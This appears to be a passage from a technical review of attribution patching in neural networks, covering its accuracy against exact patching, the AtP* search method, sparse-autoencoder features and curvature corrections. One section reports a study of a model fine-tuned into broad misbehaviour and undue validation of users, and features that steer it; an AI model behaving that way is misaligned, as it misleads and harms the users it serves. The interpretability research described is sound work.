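| GPT-2 Medium | 0.671 | 0.961 | 0.551 |
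| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.728 | 0.981 | 0.507 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.879 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.684 | 0.933 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |

Attention outputs have the highest correlations in six of the eight models, at least 0.879 in each. This agrees with Nanda's results. The two exceptions, GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B, are the deepest models in the table, with 36 and 28 layers, which might suggest that errors build up with depth. However, Gemma2-2B has 26 layers and a correlation of 0.942, so depth can't be the whole explanation.

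Jafari and colleagues' correlation of 0.195 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Small is compatible with Nanda's finding of good estimates for every MLP layer but the first. Jafari and colleagues pool all twelve layers into one coefficient. Points far from the average influence that coefficient most, so one layer with large effects and bad estimates can lower it. They also single out the first MLP layer as unreliable in this model. A low pooled correlation is therefore a reason to look at the layers separately before giving up on the estimates.

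The table covers a single task with short, templated sentences. Even on that task, MLP correlations range from 0.006 to 0.910 across models, so one model's result does not reliably predict another's.

### A weak correlation with a useful ranking

An early study, by Syed and colleagues in 2023, found that estimates could correlate weakly with exact effects and still be useful. They examined the connections between components in a four-layer attention-only model as it predicted the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. When they plotted the estimated effect of corrupting each connection against the exact effect, $R^2$ was only 0.27 and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531. Saturated neurons can't explain the weak correlation, because the model has no MLP layers.

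The same study used the estimates to search for circuits. Earlier researchers had worked out by hand which connections matter for three tasks: IOI, the documentation task, and a "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 Small must complete a range of years with a later year. Syed and colleagues ranked the connections by the absolute value of their estimates and checked whether those in the known circuits ranked near the top. They compared the results with those of ACDC, an automated method that removes connections one by one using exact patching. The estimates did best on two of the three tasks, and ACDC did best on the third.

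These results are compatible because they measure different things. The score for circuit recovery was the area under a ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it. The sizes of the estimates don't affect this score, and neither does the order of connections within the circuit. Suppose a model has ten connections, three of which form the circuit:

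| Connection | Exact effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit connection 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Circuit connection 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Circuit connection 3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Each of the seven others | 0 | 0 |

Two of the three estimates that matter are off by 0.7, and $R^2$ is only 0.22. But all of the circuit's connections rank above the others, so the area under the curve is 1, the maximum.

For IOI, too, connections in the circuit tended to have estimates further from zero than connections outside it. Only six connections outside the circuit had estimates above 0.25 or below −0.25.

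Syed and colleagues take the slope of 0.531 to mean that the estimates make connections look about twice as important as they are. The slope alone doesn't support this. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations:

$$\text{slope} = r \, \frac{\text{SD of exact effects}}{\text{SD of estimates}}.$$

An $R^2$ of 0.27 means that $r$ is about 0.52, so the ratio is 0.531/0.52, or about 1.02. The estimates and the exact effects are therefore spread out almost equally, and the slope is shallow because the points are scattered. Swapping the axes would give a slope of 0.27/0.531, or 0.51, which by the same reasoning would mean that the estimates are half as large as they should be. In the example above, the slope is 0.47 even though the two columns contain the same numbers in a different order.

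The evidence of overestimation is better for a few individual connections. For the connection with the most extreme estimate, the logit difference rose steeply at first and then flattened as the activation moved gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value. A straight line drawn from the starting slope therefore overshot the true effect. Other outliers behaved the same way.

Recovering a known circuit is also limited evidence of accuracy, because the human researchers who identified the circuits used for scoring may have missed connections that matter. Syed and colleagues acknowledge this and add that researchers cannot run this test on a behaviour whose circuit is unknown. On the documentation task, they found that using the estimates to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest worked better than using the estimates alone.

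### Two models that control robots

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) compares estimated and exact effects in two models that control robots, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Both are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Each combines a model that processes images and text with a smaller transformer, the action module, which refines random noise step by step into a sequence of movements.

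Wulff and Cangelosi drew 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations of ten household-style tasks. They corrupted only the instruction, by replacing words with synonyms or more general terms, reversing directions such as "left" and "right", naming objects that weren't in the scene, or deleting the text. They then patched clean activations into the corrupted run. The nodes were the outputs of attention blocks in the action module, and the metric was the module's training loss, which measures how far its refinement step is from the one that leads to the recorded movement.

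The two models gave opposite results:

| Model | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| π0.5 without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

Neither correlation for π0.5 is statistically significant. The reported p-values imply about 63 data points for π0.5 and 98 for GR00T N1.7. If the points were independent, a sample of 63 would put the true Pearson correlation for π0.5 between about −0.16 and 0.33. That range includes a weak relationship but excludes one as strong as GR00T N1.7's.

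The worst errors in π0.5 came from instructions with reversed directions. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35, so the estimates had the wrong sign and were far too small in magnitude. A negative effect means that restoring the clean activation reduced the loss, so the estimates missed layers that carry information about direction. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a threshold or saturation may be responsible.

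These instructions can't explain the whole failure, though. Without them, the Spearman correlation rises to 0.251, which is still not significant at the 5% level, and the Pearson correlation hardly changes.

It is unclear why the estimates are better for GR00T N1.7 than for π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the approximation gets worse further from the output because a patch then passes through more nonlinear steps. But the estimates are good for GR00T N1.7, even though its action module has 32 layers. The paper is also inconsistent about where π0.5's estimates fail. One passage puts the largest gaps in the early layers, while another describes the gap as growing in later ones. The models also differ in how instructions reach the action module. In π0.5, the action module attends jointly with the image-and-text model, whereas in GR00T N1.7 it receives instructions through separate attention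 layers. With only two models, the study can't isolate the effect of that difference.

The comparison covers only some of the layers, which Wulff and Cangelosi chose partly from the estimates. It can therefore reveal bad estimates in those layers, but not an important layer that they left out because of the estimates. Still, the result for π0.5 is a strong reason to check the estimates against some exact patches in any new type of model before relying on them.

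### Features from sparse autoencoders

Much recent work applies attribution patching to sparse autoencoder features instead of heads or neurons. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is a feature, and many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, and neurons 32.6.

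For an activation vector $a$, the autoencoder gives

$$a = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \epsilon,$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\epsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Most of the $f_i$ are zero on any given input. To patch a feature, a researcher changes its $f_i$ and leaves the other terms alone.

The estimate for a feature needs only the gradient $g$ of the metric with respect to $a$, which the ordinary backward pass supplies. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to $f_i$ is $v_i^\top g$, so

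$$\hat E(f_i) = \big(f_i^{\text{source}} - f_i^{\text{base}}\big)\, v_i^\top g.$$

If a feature's activity falls from 2 in the base run to 0 in the source run, and $v_i^\top g$ is 0.3, the estimate is −0.6. The estimates for all the features, plus the one for $\epsilon$, add up to the estimate for the whole residual stream vector. Each feature's patch is smaller than a patch of the whole vector, so a linear approximation should be more reliable.

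Exact patching soon becomes impractical for features because there are so many of them. Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. That makes about 590,000 features at every token position. By their figures, about 1,900 of these are active at a typical token, so patching every active feature in a ten-token prompt would take about 19,000 runs.

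Larger models and longer texts make the problem worse. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript has thousands to millions of feature activations.

#### Checks in a small model and a large one

Marks and colleagues tested the estimates on 30 inputs such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". Each point in their plots is one feature, or one error term $\epsilon$, at one token position of one input. The estimates were generally good. The main exceptions were the first MLP layer and the residual stream in early layers, where the estimates were too small.

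Nanda had found attribution patching inaccurate in the same two places in GPT-2 Small, but patch size is a less convincing explanation here because a single feature is a much smaller patch than a whole residual stream vector. Marks and colleagues switched to integrated gradients, a slower method that averages gradients taken at several points, and found it much more accurate for these nodes.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, made a similar comparison in a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the residual stream halfway through the model. They set each feature to zero instead of to its value on a second prompt, so only features active on the original prompt could have an effect. The metric was the difference between the logits of two possible next words.

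Templeton and colleagues used two test prompts, one of which was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The model has to get from Bryant to Los Angeles, then to California, then to Sacramento. They zeroed each active feature in turn and compared the exact effects with the estimates. The five features with the largest exact effects also had the five largest estimates, though in a different order. These features represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers.

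Ranking features by activity would have missed most of these. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. Of the ten features with the largest exact effects, eight were among the top ten by estimate but only three were among the top ten by activity. Across both test prompts, the exact effects correlated at about 0.81 with the estimates and 0.12 with activity.

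Templeton and colleagues zeroed all the active features, not just those with large estimates, so their test could reveal false negatives. Two of the ten most influential features on the Bryant prompt fell outside the estimated top ten, although both may have ranked just below it. But the evidence comes from two prompts, and the researchers call the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked. They also tested only one layer, halfway through the model, so a patch passes through only half the layers before it reaches the output.

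#### Estimates followed by interventions

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used the estimates at OpenAI to look for features that cause bad behaviour. They don't name the model they studied, but the autoencoders they typically use have two million features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an autoencoder of that size, trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model.

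Dupre la Tour and Mossing studied a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that then began to misbehave more broadly. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. For each feature, they estimated how much replacing its activity with its average over many prompts would change the probability of each answer. They selected the 100 features whose estimates differed most between the bad answers and the good ones. In a second experiment, they did the same with 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed a user's beliefs.

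The researchers followed up the estimates with steering rather than exact patching. They pushed the model's activations along a feature's direction while it wrote new answers, and had GPT-5 grade the results. Steering with many of the 100 features increased or reduced the bad behaviour. These features had an effect more often, and a larger one on average, than 100 features chosen because their activity differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. The same feature, which the researchers associate with provocative language, ranked first in both experiments. Steering a well-behaved model with it increased broad misbehaviour by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

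This is good evidence that the estimates helped to find features that can influence behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because steering and patching measure different effects. The estimate is of how the probability of an existing answer would change if a feature returned to its average activity. Steering pushes the feature to a chosen strength and measures the effect on new answers. A feature could have a small effect when patched and a large one when steered, for instance because it was barely active in the original answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also warn that saturation can make the estimate poor.

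Zeroing a feature is closer to what the estimates approximate. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares ordinary language models with versions trained to resist adversarial inputs. The study selected the 100 features with the highest estimates, zeroed each one in a real forward pass, and measured the KL divergence from the original predictions. A first-order estimate of this divergence would always be zero.

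Both studies intervened on features that the estimates had already ranked highly, which is a poor way to find false negatives.

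## Experiments on finding the most important components

Attribution patching can work as a filter despite errors in its estimates, as long as the important nodes rank near the top. Kramár and colleagues tested this by counting the forward passes needed to find the $K$ nodes with the largest true effects and confirm each one by exact patching. They compared attribution patching, with and without their corrections, against four search methods that use no gradients.

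### The cost of a search

The search has two stages. The method first gives every node an estimate. The researcher then verifies the nodes, patching each one exactly and starting with the largest estimate. The search for the top $K$ ends when the last of them turns up, so it costs

$$C(K) = C_{\text{est}} + \max_{n \,\in\, \text{top } K} \operatorname{rank}(n),$$

where $C_{\text{est}}$ is the compute for the estimates, measured in forward passes, and $\operatorname{rank}(n)$ is the node's place in the estimated ranking. An oracle that knew the true order would need only $K$ passes.

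Suppose the estimates take 4 passes and rank every node correctly, except that the node with the tenth-largest effect is in 5,000th place. Finding the top nine nodes takes 13 passes. Finding the top ten takes 5,004, and so does finding the top 1,000, because both searches must continue until they reach the misplaced node. False positives matter much less, since ten unimportant nodes at the top of the ranking would add only ten passes.

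This imbalance suits how researchers use the estimates, since verification exposes false positives but not false negatives. The measure is strict, though, so Kramár and colleagues also report how many passes it takes to find 90% of the top nodes. In the example, it takes 13 passes for the top ten and 904 for the top 1,000.

Calculating $C(K)$ requires the exact effect of every node. Researchers in an ordinary study don't have these effects, so they can't tell when they have found all of the top $K$ nodes.

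### Models, nodes and prompts

Kramár and colleagues used four Pythia models, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. They searched attention nodes (each head's query, key, value and output at each position) separately from neuron nodes (each neuron's output at each position). They patched source values into a clean base run and used the negative log probability of the base prompt's next token as the metric.

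They began with three single prompt pairs:

| Pair | Base prompt and next token | Source prompt and next token |
|---|---|---|
| City | "City: Barcelona, Country:" → "Spain" | The same with "Beijing" → "China" |
| Names | "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" → "Jessica" | The same with "Ashley" as the third name → "Michael" |
| Random text | "Her biggest worry was the festival might suffer and people might erroneously" → "think" | "also think that there should be the same rules or regulations when" → "it" |

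In the city prompts, a line break separates the city from the word "Country". The main comparison used attention nodes for the names pair. It used neuron nodes for the city pair because earlier research suggests that early MLP layers matter for recalling facts. The experiments used both kinds of node for the random pair, which comes from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The random pair's two prompts have almost nothing in common, so patching between them doesn't isolate any particular behaviour.

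The other two tests average over many pairs. The test for attention nodes uses the reduced IOI task, with 120 pairs. The test for neuron nodes uses 100 pairs in which the model chooses between "a" and "an". Small models did badly at choosing the article until Kramár and colleagues put two solved examples before each question, one with "a pear" and one with "an orange".

Pythia-410M, the smallest model, has 24 layers, each with 16 heads and 4,096 neurons. This gives 23,040 attention nodes on the 15-token names prompt and 688,128 neuron nodes on the 7-token city prompt. Finding the true ranking takes one pass per node, so the experiments cover only a few prompts.

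### Searching without gradients

The simplest alternative is to patch nodes one at a time in random order. On average, this method must patch ten elevenths of all nodes to find the top ten. For Pythia-410M on the city prompt, that is about 626,000 neurons.

With many prompt pairs, a better version works in rounds. Each round patches every unverified node on one new pair, ranks the nodes by their average effect so far, and verifies the top-ranked nodes on all pairs. Nodes that matter on many pairs therefore tend to be found early. For 120 pairs, each round verifies 1/120 of the nodes, so screening and verification take about the same number of passes.

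The other three competing methods patch several nodes in one pass. They assume additivity, meaning that the effect of patching a set of nodes is roughly the sum of the effects of patching each node alone.

**Subsampling** patches random subsets. Each node enters a subset with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the estimate for a node is

$$\hat E_{\text{SS}}(n) = \text{mean effect of subsets with } n \;-\; \text{mean effect of subsets without } n.$$

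Each pass provides some information about every node. But at $p = 0.03$, a subset of Pythia-410M's neurons on the city prompt contains about 20,600 nodes. Any one node's effect is hard to distinguish among so many, so the method needs many subsets. Kramár and colleagues used inclusion probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03, after finding early on that larger values did worse.

**Blocks** assigns the nodes at random to fixed groups and patches each group as a whole. It then goes through the groups from the largest effect to the smallest, patching their members individually. Large groups take fewer passes to screen but more to search. Suppose that the top 100 neurons in the city example lie in 100 different groups, and that those groups have the largest effects. The search would then take:

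| Nodes per group | Passes to screen the groups | Passes to search 100 groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34,407 | 2,000 | 36,407 |
| 60 | 11,469 | 6,000 | 17,469 |
| 250 | 2,753 | 25,000 | 27,753 |

Attribution patching could find the same 100 neurons in 104 passes if its ranking were perfect. It can therefore make many ranking mistakes and still use fewer passes than Blocks.

**Hierarchical** search puts small groups inside larger ones and divides a group further only if its effect is large. If each group splits into $B$ parts and only one of $N$ nodes has any effect, finding it takes about

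$$B \log_B N = \frac{B}{\ln B} \ln N$$

passes. The factor $B/\ln B$ is smallest at $B = e \approx 2.72$, so Kramár and colleagues split each group into three. One important node among 531,441 would take 36 passes to find. Real models are less convenient, because a large group contains many other effects that can hide the important one or cancel it.

Subsampling, Blocks and Hierarchical have settings to tune, unlike attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues chose the settings that needed the least compute in these same experiments, using five random seeds for each. If anything, this favours those three methods, since a researcher with a new prompt wouldn't know the best settings in advance.

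### How the methods compared

The full method, AtP*, adds the QK fix and GradDrop to attribution patching. The QK fix doesn't apply to neurons, so for them AtP* adds only GradDrop.

On the city and names pairs, attribution patching needed much less compute overall than any of the rival methods, and AtP* improved on it significantly. The rival methods generally did better than patching in random order. In Pythia-12B, AtP* still ranked some of the top nodes far down, but the compute needed to find 90% of the top nodes shows that these low-ranked ones were a small minority.

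Kramár and colleagues also used the city pair to document the misses that their corrections fix, so the other prompts better test how well the corrections generalize. Attribution patching and AtP* were only somewhat less effective on the random pair, which Kramár and colleagues take as tentative evidence that the method works even without a closely matched source prompt or a clear-cut circuit. However, they tested only one random pair, which they chose so that Pythia-410M predicted the next token well in both prompts.

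Attribution patching also did well on the two sets of prompt pairs, and the QK fix was particularly helpful on the reduced IOI task. GradDrop was less useful on these sets because averaging over pairs already reduces the number of components missed due to cancellation.

#### Summarising a whole curve

To compare methods across models, Kramár and colleagues reduce each cost curve to one number, the relative cost $R$. It averages the ratio of a method's cost to the oracle's over all values of $K$:

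$$\ln R = \frac{\sum_K \frac{1}{K} \ln \frac{C(K)}{K}}{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}}.$$

An oracle scores 1. The logarithm keeps a few very large values from dominating the average. Weighting by $1/K$ makes the top ten nodes count about as much as the next 90, or the 900 after those.

Because small values of $K$ count for so much, estimates that take a lot of compute up front score worse on this measure. For Pythia-410M, plain attribution patching takes about as much compute as 4 forward passes, and AtP* takes up to about 29. If both methods ranked the top 1,000 nodes perfectly, plain attribution patching would score about 1.6 and AtP* about 3.5. But the extra 25 passes hardly matter to someone verifying 1,000 nodes.

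In the published comparison, AtP* looks worse by this measure than attribution patching with the QK fix alone, because AtP* adds GradDrop, which takes extra compute even though it removes false negatives. Kramár and colleagues therefore advise consulting the full cost curves. The extra compute matters more to a researcher who wants only the five most important heads, while the missed nodes matter more to one who plans to verify thousands of neurons.

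### A bound on the nodes that the search missed

After verifying the top of the ranking, a researcher knows the exact effects of those nodes but nothing certain about the rest. Kramár and colleagues use subsampling to put an upper limit on the effect of any node that the search may have missed. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set aside the nodes with the highest AtP* estimates, for example the top 1,024.
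2. Patch random subsets of the remaining nodes and record the effect of each subset.
3. For each node, calculate the mean effect of the subsets that contain it and of those that don't, along with the standard deviations.
4. Pick a threshold $\theta$ and test, for each node, whether the data rule out an effect of that size or larger.
5. Find the smallest $\theta$ that the data rule out for every node.

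The test in step 4 is a one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming that the groups have equal variances. A typical significance test starts from the assumption that a node has no effect. This one starts from the assumption that the node has an effect of at least $\theta$, because that is the possibility the researcher wants to exclude. Write $\bar{\imath}_+$ and $\bar{\imath}_-$ for the mean effects with and without the node, $s_+$ and $s_-$ for the standard deviations, and $m_+$ and $m_-$ for the numbers of subsets. The test statistic is

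$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar{\imath}_+ - \bar{\imath}_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/m_+ + s_-^2/m_-}}.$$

The statistic $t$ measures how many standard errors the observed difference lies below the threshold $\theta$. If $t$ is large, an effect as big as $\theta$ would be unlikely to produce such a small difference.

Suppose a researcher patches 10,000 subsets with $p = 0.03$, so that about 300 contain a given node and 9,700 don't. If subset effects have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is

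$$\sqrt{0.25/300 + 0.25/9{,}700} \approx 0.029.$$

For 99% confidence, $t$ must be at least about 2.34. If the observed difference is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.029, the smallest threshold we can rule out is 0.05 + 2.34 × 0.029, or about 0.12. Using four times as many subsets would halve the standard error and, for the same observed difference, lower this threshold to about 0.08.

The limit for the whole remainder is the largest of the limits for its individual nodes. This limit needs no further adjustment for the number of tests, because the researcher concludes that no node exceeds $\theta$ only if every node's test rules that out. If some node does exceed $\theta$, its own test has at most a 1% chance of wrongly ruling that out.

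The drawback is that the result is cautious when there are many nodes. If 100,000 nodes all had no effect, the largest difference would still be about 4.5 standard errors by chance. With the standard error above, the overall limit would then be about 0.2.

#### When the bound can fail

The calculation depends on additivity. Suppose that patching nodes $n$ and $n'$ together adds an interaction $\sigma_{nn'}$ to the sum of their separate effects. A subset that contains $n$ includes each other node with probability $p$, so it picks up a fraction $p$ of $n$'s interactions on average. Effects and interactions that don't involve $n$ are equally common in the two groups and cancel in the difference. The expected estimate is therefore

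$$E(n) + p \sum_{n' \neq n} \sigma_{nn'}.$$

If a node has 1,000 interactions of −0.01 each, the estimate is too low by 0.1 at $p = 0.01$ and by 0.3 at $p = 0.03$. Patching more subsets doesn't reduce this bias, so the limit can be too low however many are patched. A smaller $p$ reduces the bias, but each node then appears in fewer subsets, which makes the estimates noisier.

The test also assumes that the effects of the subsets are roughly normally distributed, without much skew. Kramár and colleagues found that this tended to hold when they inspected the data. They suggest that a bootstrap, which resamples the measured effects instead of assuming a distribution, may be more reliable but would take more compute.

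They tried the procedure at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. In a single-pair example that contained a large missed node, the limit fell to that node's true effect reasonably early. In an example with many pairs and no large missed node, the limit kept falling as they added subsets.

The bound is especially efficient with many pairs, because each subset uses one randomly chosen pair, so the number of subsets doesn't have to grow with the number of pairs. Verifying 1,024 nodes on all 120 IOI pairs takes 122,880 passes. Kramár and colleagues found that the bound required substantially less compute than this verification.

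### Recommendations and limits

The best choice of method depends on the size of the nodes and the number of prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues recommend:

| Nodes | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values and head outputs | AtP* | Attribution patching with the QK fix |
| Neurons | AtP* | Plain attribution patching |
| Whole layers or windows of layers | Exact patching, or Blocks if that takes too many passes | Exact patching, or subsampling if that takes too many passes |

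Researchers who need to be confident that they haven't missed anything important should verify the top nodes and then calculate the bound. Those who aren't very concerned about false negatives can skip the bound, and if they aren't very concerned about false positives either, they can sometimes skip verification too.

The recommendations for whole layers are the least certain, since the experiments included only small nodes.

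Kramár and colleagues tested how well the estimates rank nodes, which leaves open whether the sizes of the estimates are right. They also didn't count false positives or compare their top nodes with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand.

The experiments comparing the methods' compute use also used noising throughout. The AtP* rankings got worse under denoising, for unexplained reasons, so researchers who denoise have less reason to trust the recommendations and more reason to verify a longer list or calculate the bound.

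### Other model families

Kramár and colleagues thought their results would probably carry over from Pythia to other language models, but had no evidence for this. The project *atp_star*, by koayon, is an unofficial implementation of AtP*. Its development list includes reproducing the original results and supporting models other than GPT-2, but the project has published no results.

Zhang and Wang found no official code either, so they wrote their own version of AtP* from the paper and applied it to Pythia-410M. Their version reduced the error of attention-head estimates from 4.4% to 2.9%. This is a weak test of AtP* because the nodes were head outputs, which the QK fix doesn't affect. Zhang and Wang also describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components that the patch moves into a different region of their activation function, whereas the original method drops the gradient through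 each layer in turn.

Their results for plain attribution patching are more informative about other models. They took the five and the ten heads with the largest exact effects and calculated what percentage were also in the estimated top five and top ten:

| Task and model | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 87.6 | 93.2 |
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 81.6 | 69.8 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 86.8 | 87.8 |
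| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6 | 86.2 |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 Small | 69.5 | 50.2 |
| Greater-than, Pythia-410M | 74.3 | 62.0 |
| Factual completion, Pythia-410M | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| Factual completion, Gemma-2-2B | 47.3 | 49.3 |
| Factual completion, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2 | 40.0 |

The accuracy of the estimates depends more on the task than on the model family. On IOI, the estimates identify most of the top heads in all four models, while on factual completion they miss more than half. The corruption also differed between these tasks, with IOI using a swapped name and factual completion using a random token in a fixed position. But this can't fully explain the gap, because the greater-than task also used random tokens and its top-five figures are much higher than those for factual completion.

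These percentages understate how well attribution patching would work in a search that checks the top estimates by activation patching, because a head just outside the estimated top five counts as a complete miss. For example, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small has the seventh-largest effect on IOI but ranks 27th by estimate, so a researcher patching heads in estimated order would find it after patching 27 of the model's 144 heads. The table doesn't show how far down the list the missing heads were in the factual task, so the number of patches needed to find them is unknown.

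Zhang and colleagues' experiments on single layers of Gemma-2-9B come closer to testing such a search. They recovered nearly all of the ten largest effects on IOI, factual completion and subject-verb agreement by verifying roughly 256 neurons, less than 2% of a layer. A search across the whole model could be harder, because the ranking would mix neurons from layers with different errors.

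## Second-order measurements of the error

Zhang and Wang measured how far a node's estimate is from its exact effect, which the node's rank doesn't show. For a typical attention head, they traced most of this error to the curvature of the metric along the patch. Adding the curvature to the estimate can correct it very well, but the correction is much less reliable for the few heads with the largest effects. For a single node, the correction also takes more compute than an exact patch.

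### Half the curvature plus a remainder

Let $f(t)$ be the metric when a node has moved a fraction $t$ of the way from its base value to its source value and the later layers have responded. The exact effect is $f(1) - f(0)$. Attribution patching estimates it by $f'(0)$, the slope at the start. Integration by parts connects the two:

$$f(1) - f(0) = f'(0) + \int_0^1 (1-t)\, f''(t)\, dt.$$

The integral is therefore the estimation error. If the curvature $f''$ were constant, the integral would equal half of it. In general a remainder $R$ accounts for any change in the curvature along the way:

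$$E - \hat E = \tfrac12 f''(0) + R, \qquad R = \int_0^1 (1-t)\big(f''(t) - f''(0)\big)\, dt.$$

If $f'''$, the rate at which the curvature changes, is at most $C$ in absolute value, then $|R| \le C/6$. Halving the patch halves the estimate, quarters the curvature term and divides $C$ by eight, which is why $R$ is called the cubic remainder. So for small enough patches, the curvature term makes up nearly all of the error.

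A node usually has many entries. If $\delta$ is the change in them and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to them, then $f''(0) = \delta^\top H \delta$. For a residual stream vector in GPT-2 Small, $H$ has about 590,000 entries. A Hessian-vector product (HVP) gives $H\delta$ without computing the whole matrix, by differentiating the gradient once more:

```
g         = gradient(metric, node)       # first backward pass
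estimate  = dot(g, delta)                # attribution patching
H_delta   = gradient(estimate, node)     # second backward pass
corrected = estimate + 0.5 * dot(delta, H_delta)
```

The second call treats `delta` as a constant. Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate, which gives a reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat E|}.$$

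A score of 0.1 means the predicted error is about 10% of the estimate. At a score of 1, the curvature term is as large as the estimate and could double it or cancel it. The prediction leaves out the cubic remainder, so it is accurate only when the curvature changes little along the patch.

To estimate a bound on the remainder, Zhang and Wang measured the curvature at the start, middle and end of each patch and used the fastest change they found. The remainder stayed within this bound for 82% of head-and-prompt pairs in GPT-2 Small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It exceeded the bound in the other cases because three points can miss the stretch where the curvature changes fastest.

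### Splitting the patch into steps

When a patch is too large for one correction, a researcher can divide it into $K$ equal steps and compute a new slope and curvature at the start of each. A step covers $1/K$ of the distance, so its remainder is at most $C/(6K^3)$. Adding up $K$ such steps gives

$$|R_K| \le \frac{C}{6K^2}.$$

Five steps thus reduce the bound 25-fold.

If a metric equals $z^3$ and a patch moves $z$ from 1 to 2, the exact effect is $8 - 1 = 7$. At $z = 1$ the slope is 3 and the curvature is 6. Attribution patching estimates 3, and half the curvature adds another 3, leaving a remainder of 1. With two equal steps, the first starts at 1 and contributes 2.25. The second starts at 1.5, where the slope is 6.75 and the curvature is 9, and contributes 4.5, for a total of 6.75.

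| Method | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 3 | 4 |
| HVP, one step | 6 | 1 |
| HVP, two steps | 6.75 | 0.25 |
| HVP, five steps | 6.96 | 0.04 |

The remainder falls exactly as $1/K^2$ here because the third derivative of $z^3$ is constant. The reliability score is 3/3 = 1, but the actual error is 4/3 of the estimate.

### Averaging gradients along the patch

Integrated gradients estimates the effect using only first derivatives. The exact effect is the average slope over the patch, since $f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt$. A researcher can therefore estimate it by averaging the slopes at several points between the node's original and patched values. This average converges to the exact effect as the number of points increases.

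The form that takes the least compute uses a single gradient, taken halfway through the patch. In the example, the slope at $z = 1.5$ is 6.75, so the midpoint estimate is off by 0.25. Constant curvature causes no error, because the slope is below its midpoint value in one half of the patch and above it by the same amount in the other. The leading remaining error is $f'''/24$, a quarter of the $f'''/6$ left by a one-step HVP.

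Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the midpoint gradient after the last layer, where they knew the exact effect without patching. Replacing the whole residual stream vector there at the final position turns the base run's output into the source run's output, so the exact effect is the difference between the two runs' metrics. In thirteen models, the midpoint estimate of a task's average effect had a median error between 0.05% and 3.8%, depending on the model.

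Many of their datasets contained every prompt pair in both directions. On such a set, averaging the ordinary estimates (with the sign reversed for swapped pairs) is the same as averaging the slopes at the two ends of the patch, which also cancels constant curvature. In the $z^3$ example, this gives (3 + 12)/2 = 7.5, and the error is twice as large as the midpoint error and has the opposite sign. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that this relation holds to leading order. The two errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases, and the midpoint error was typically 0.52 times as large as the error from averaging the two ends.

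This shortcut doesn't work for a single head. The slope at the end of the head's patch has to be measured in the base run with only that head replaced, but the source run's gradient is measured with everything else changed too. Running the model with only that head replaced already gives the exact effect.

### The five most important heads

Zhang and Wang's main test covers attention head outputs, with log probability as the metric. They take the five heads with the largest exact effects, average the absolute errors of their estimates, and divide by the range of exact effects over all heads. The table gives this top-five error in per cent, with ten gradients per head for integrated gradients:

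| Task and model | Attribution patching | One-step HVP | Five-step HVP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Factual completion, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 | not run |
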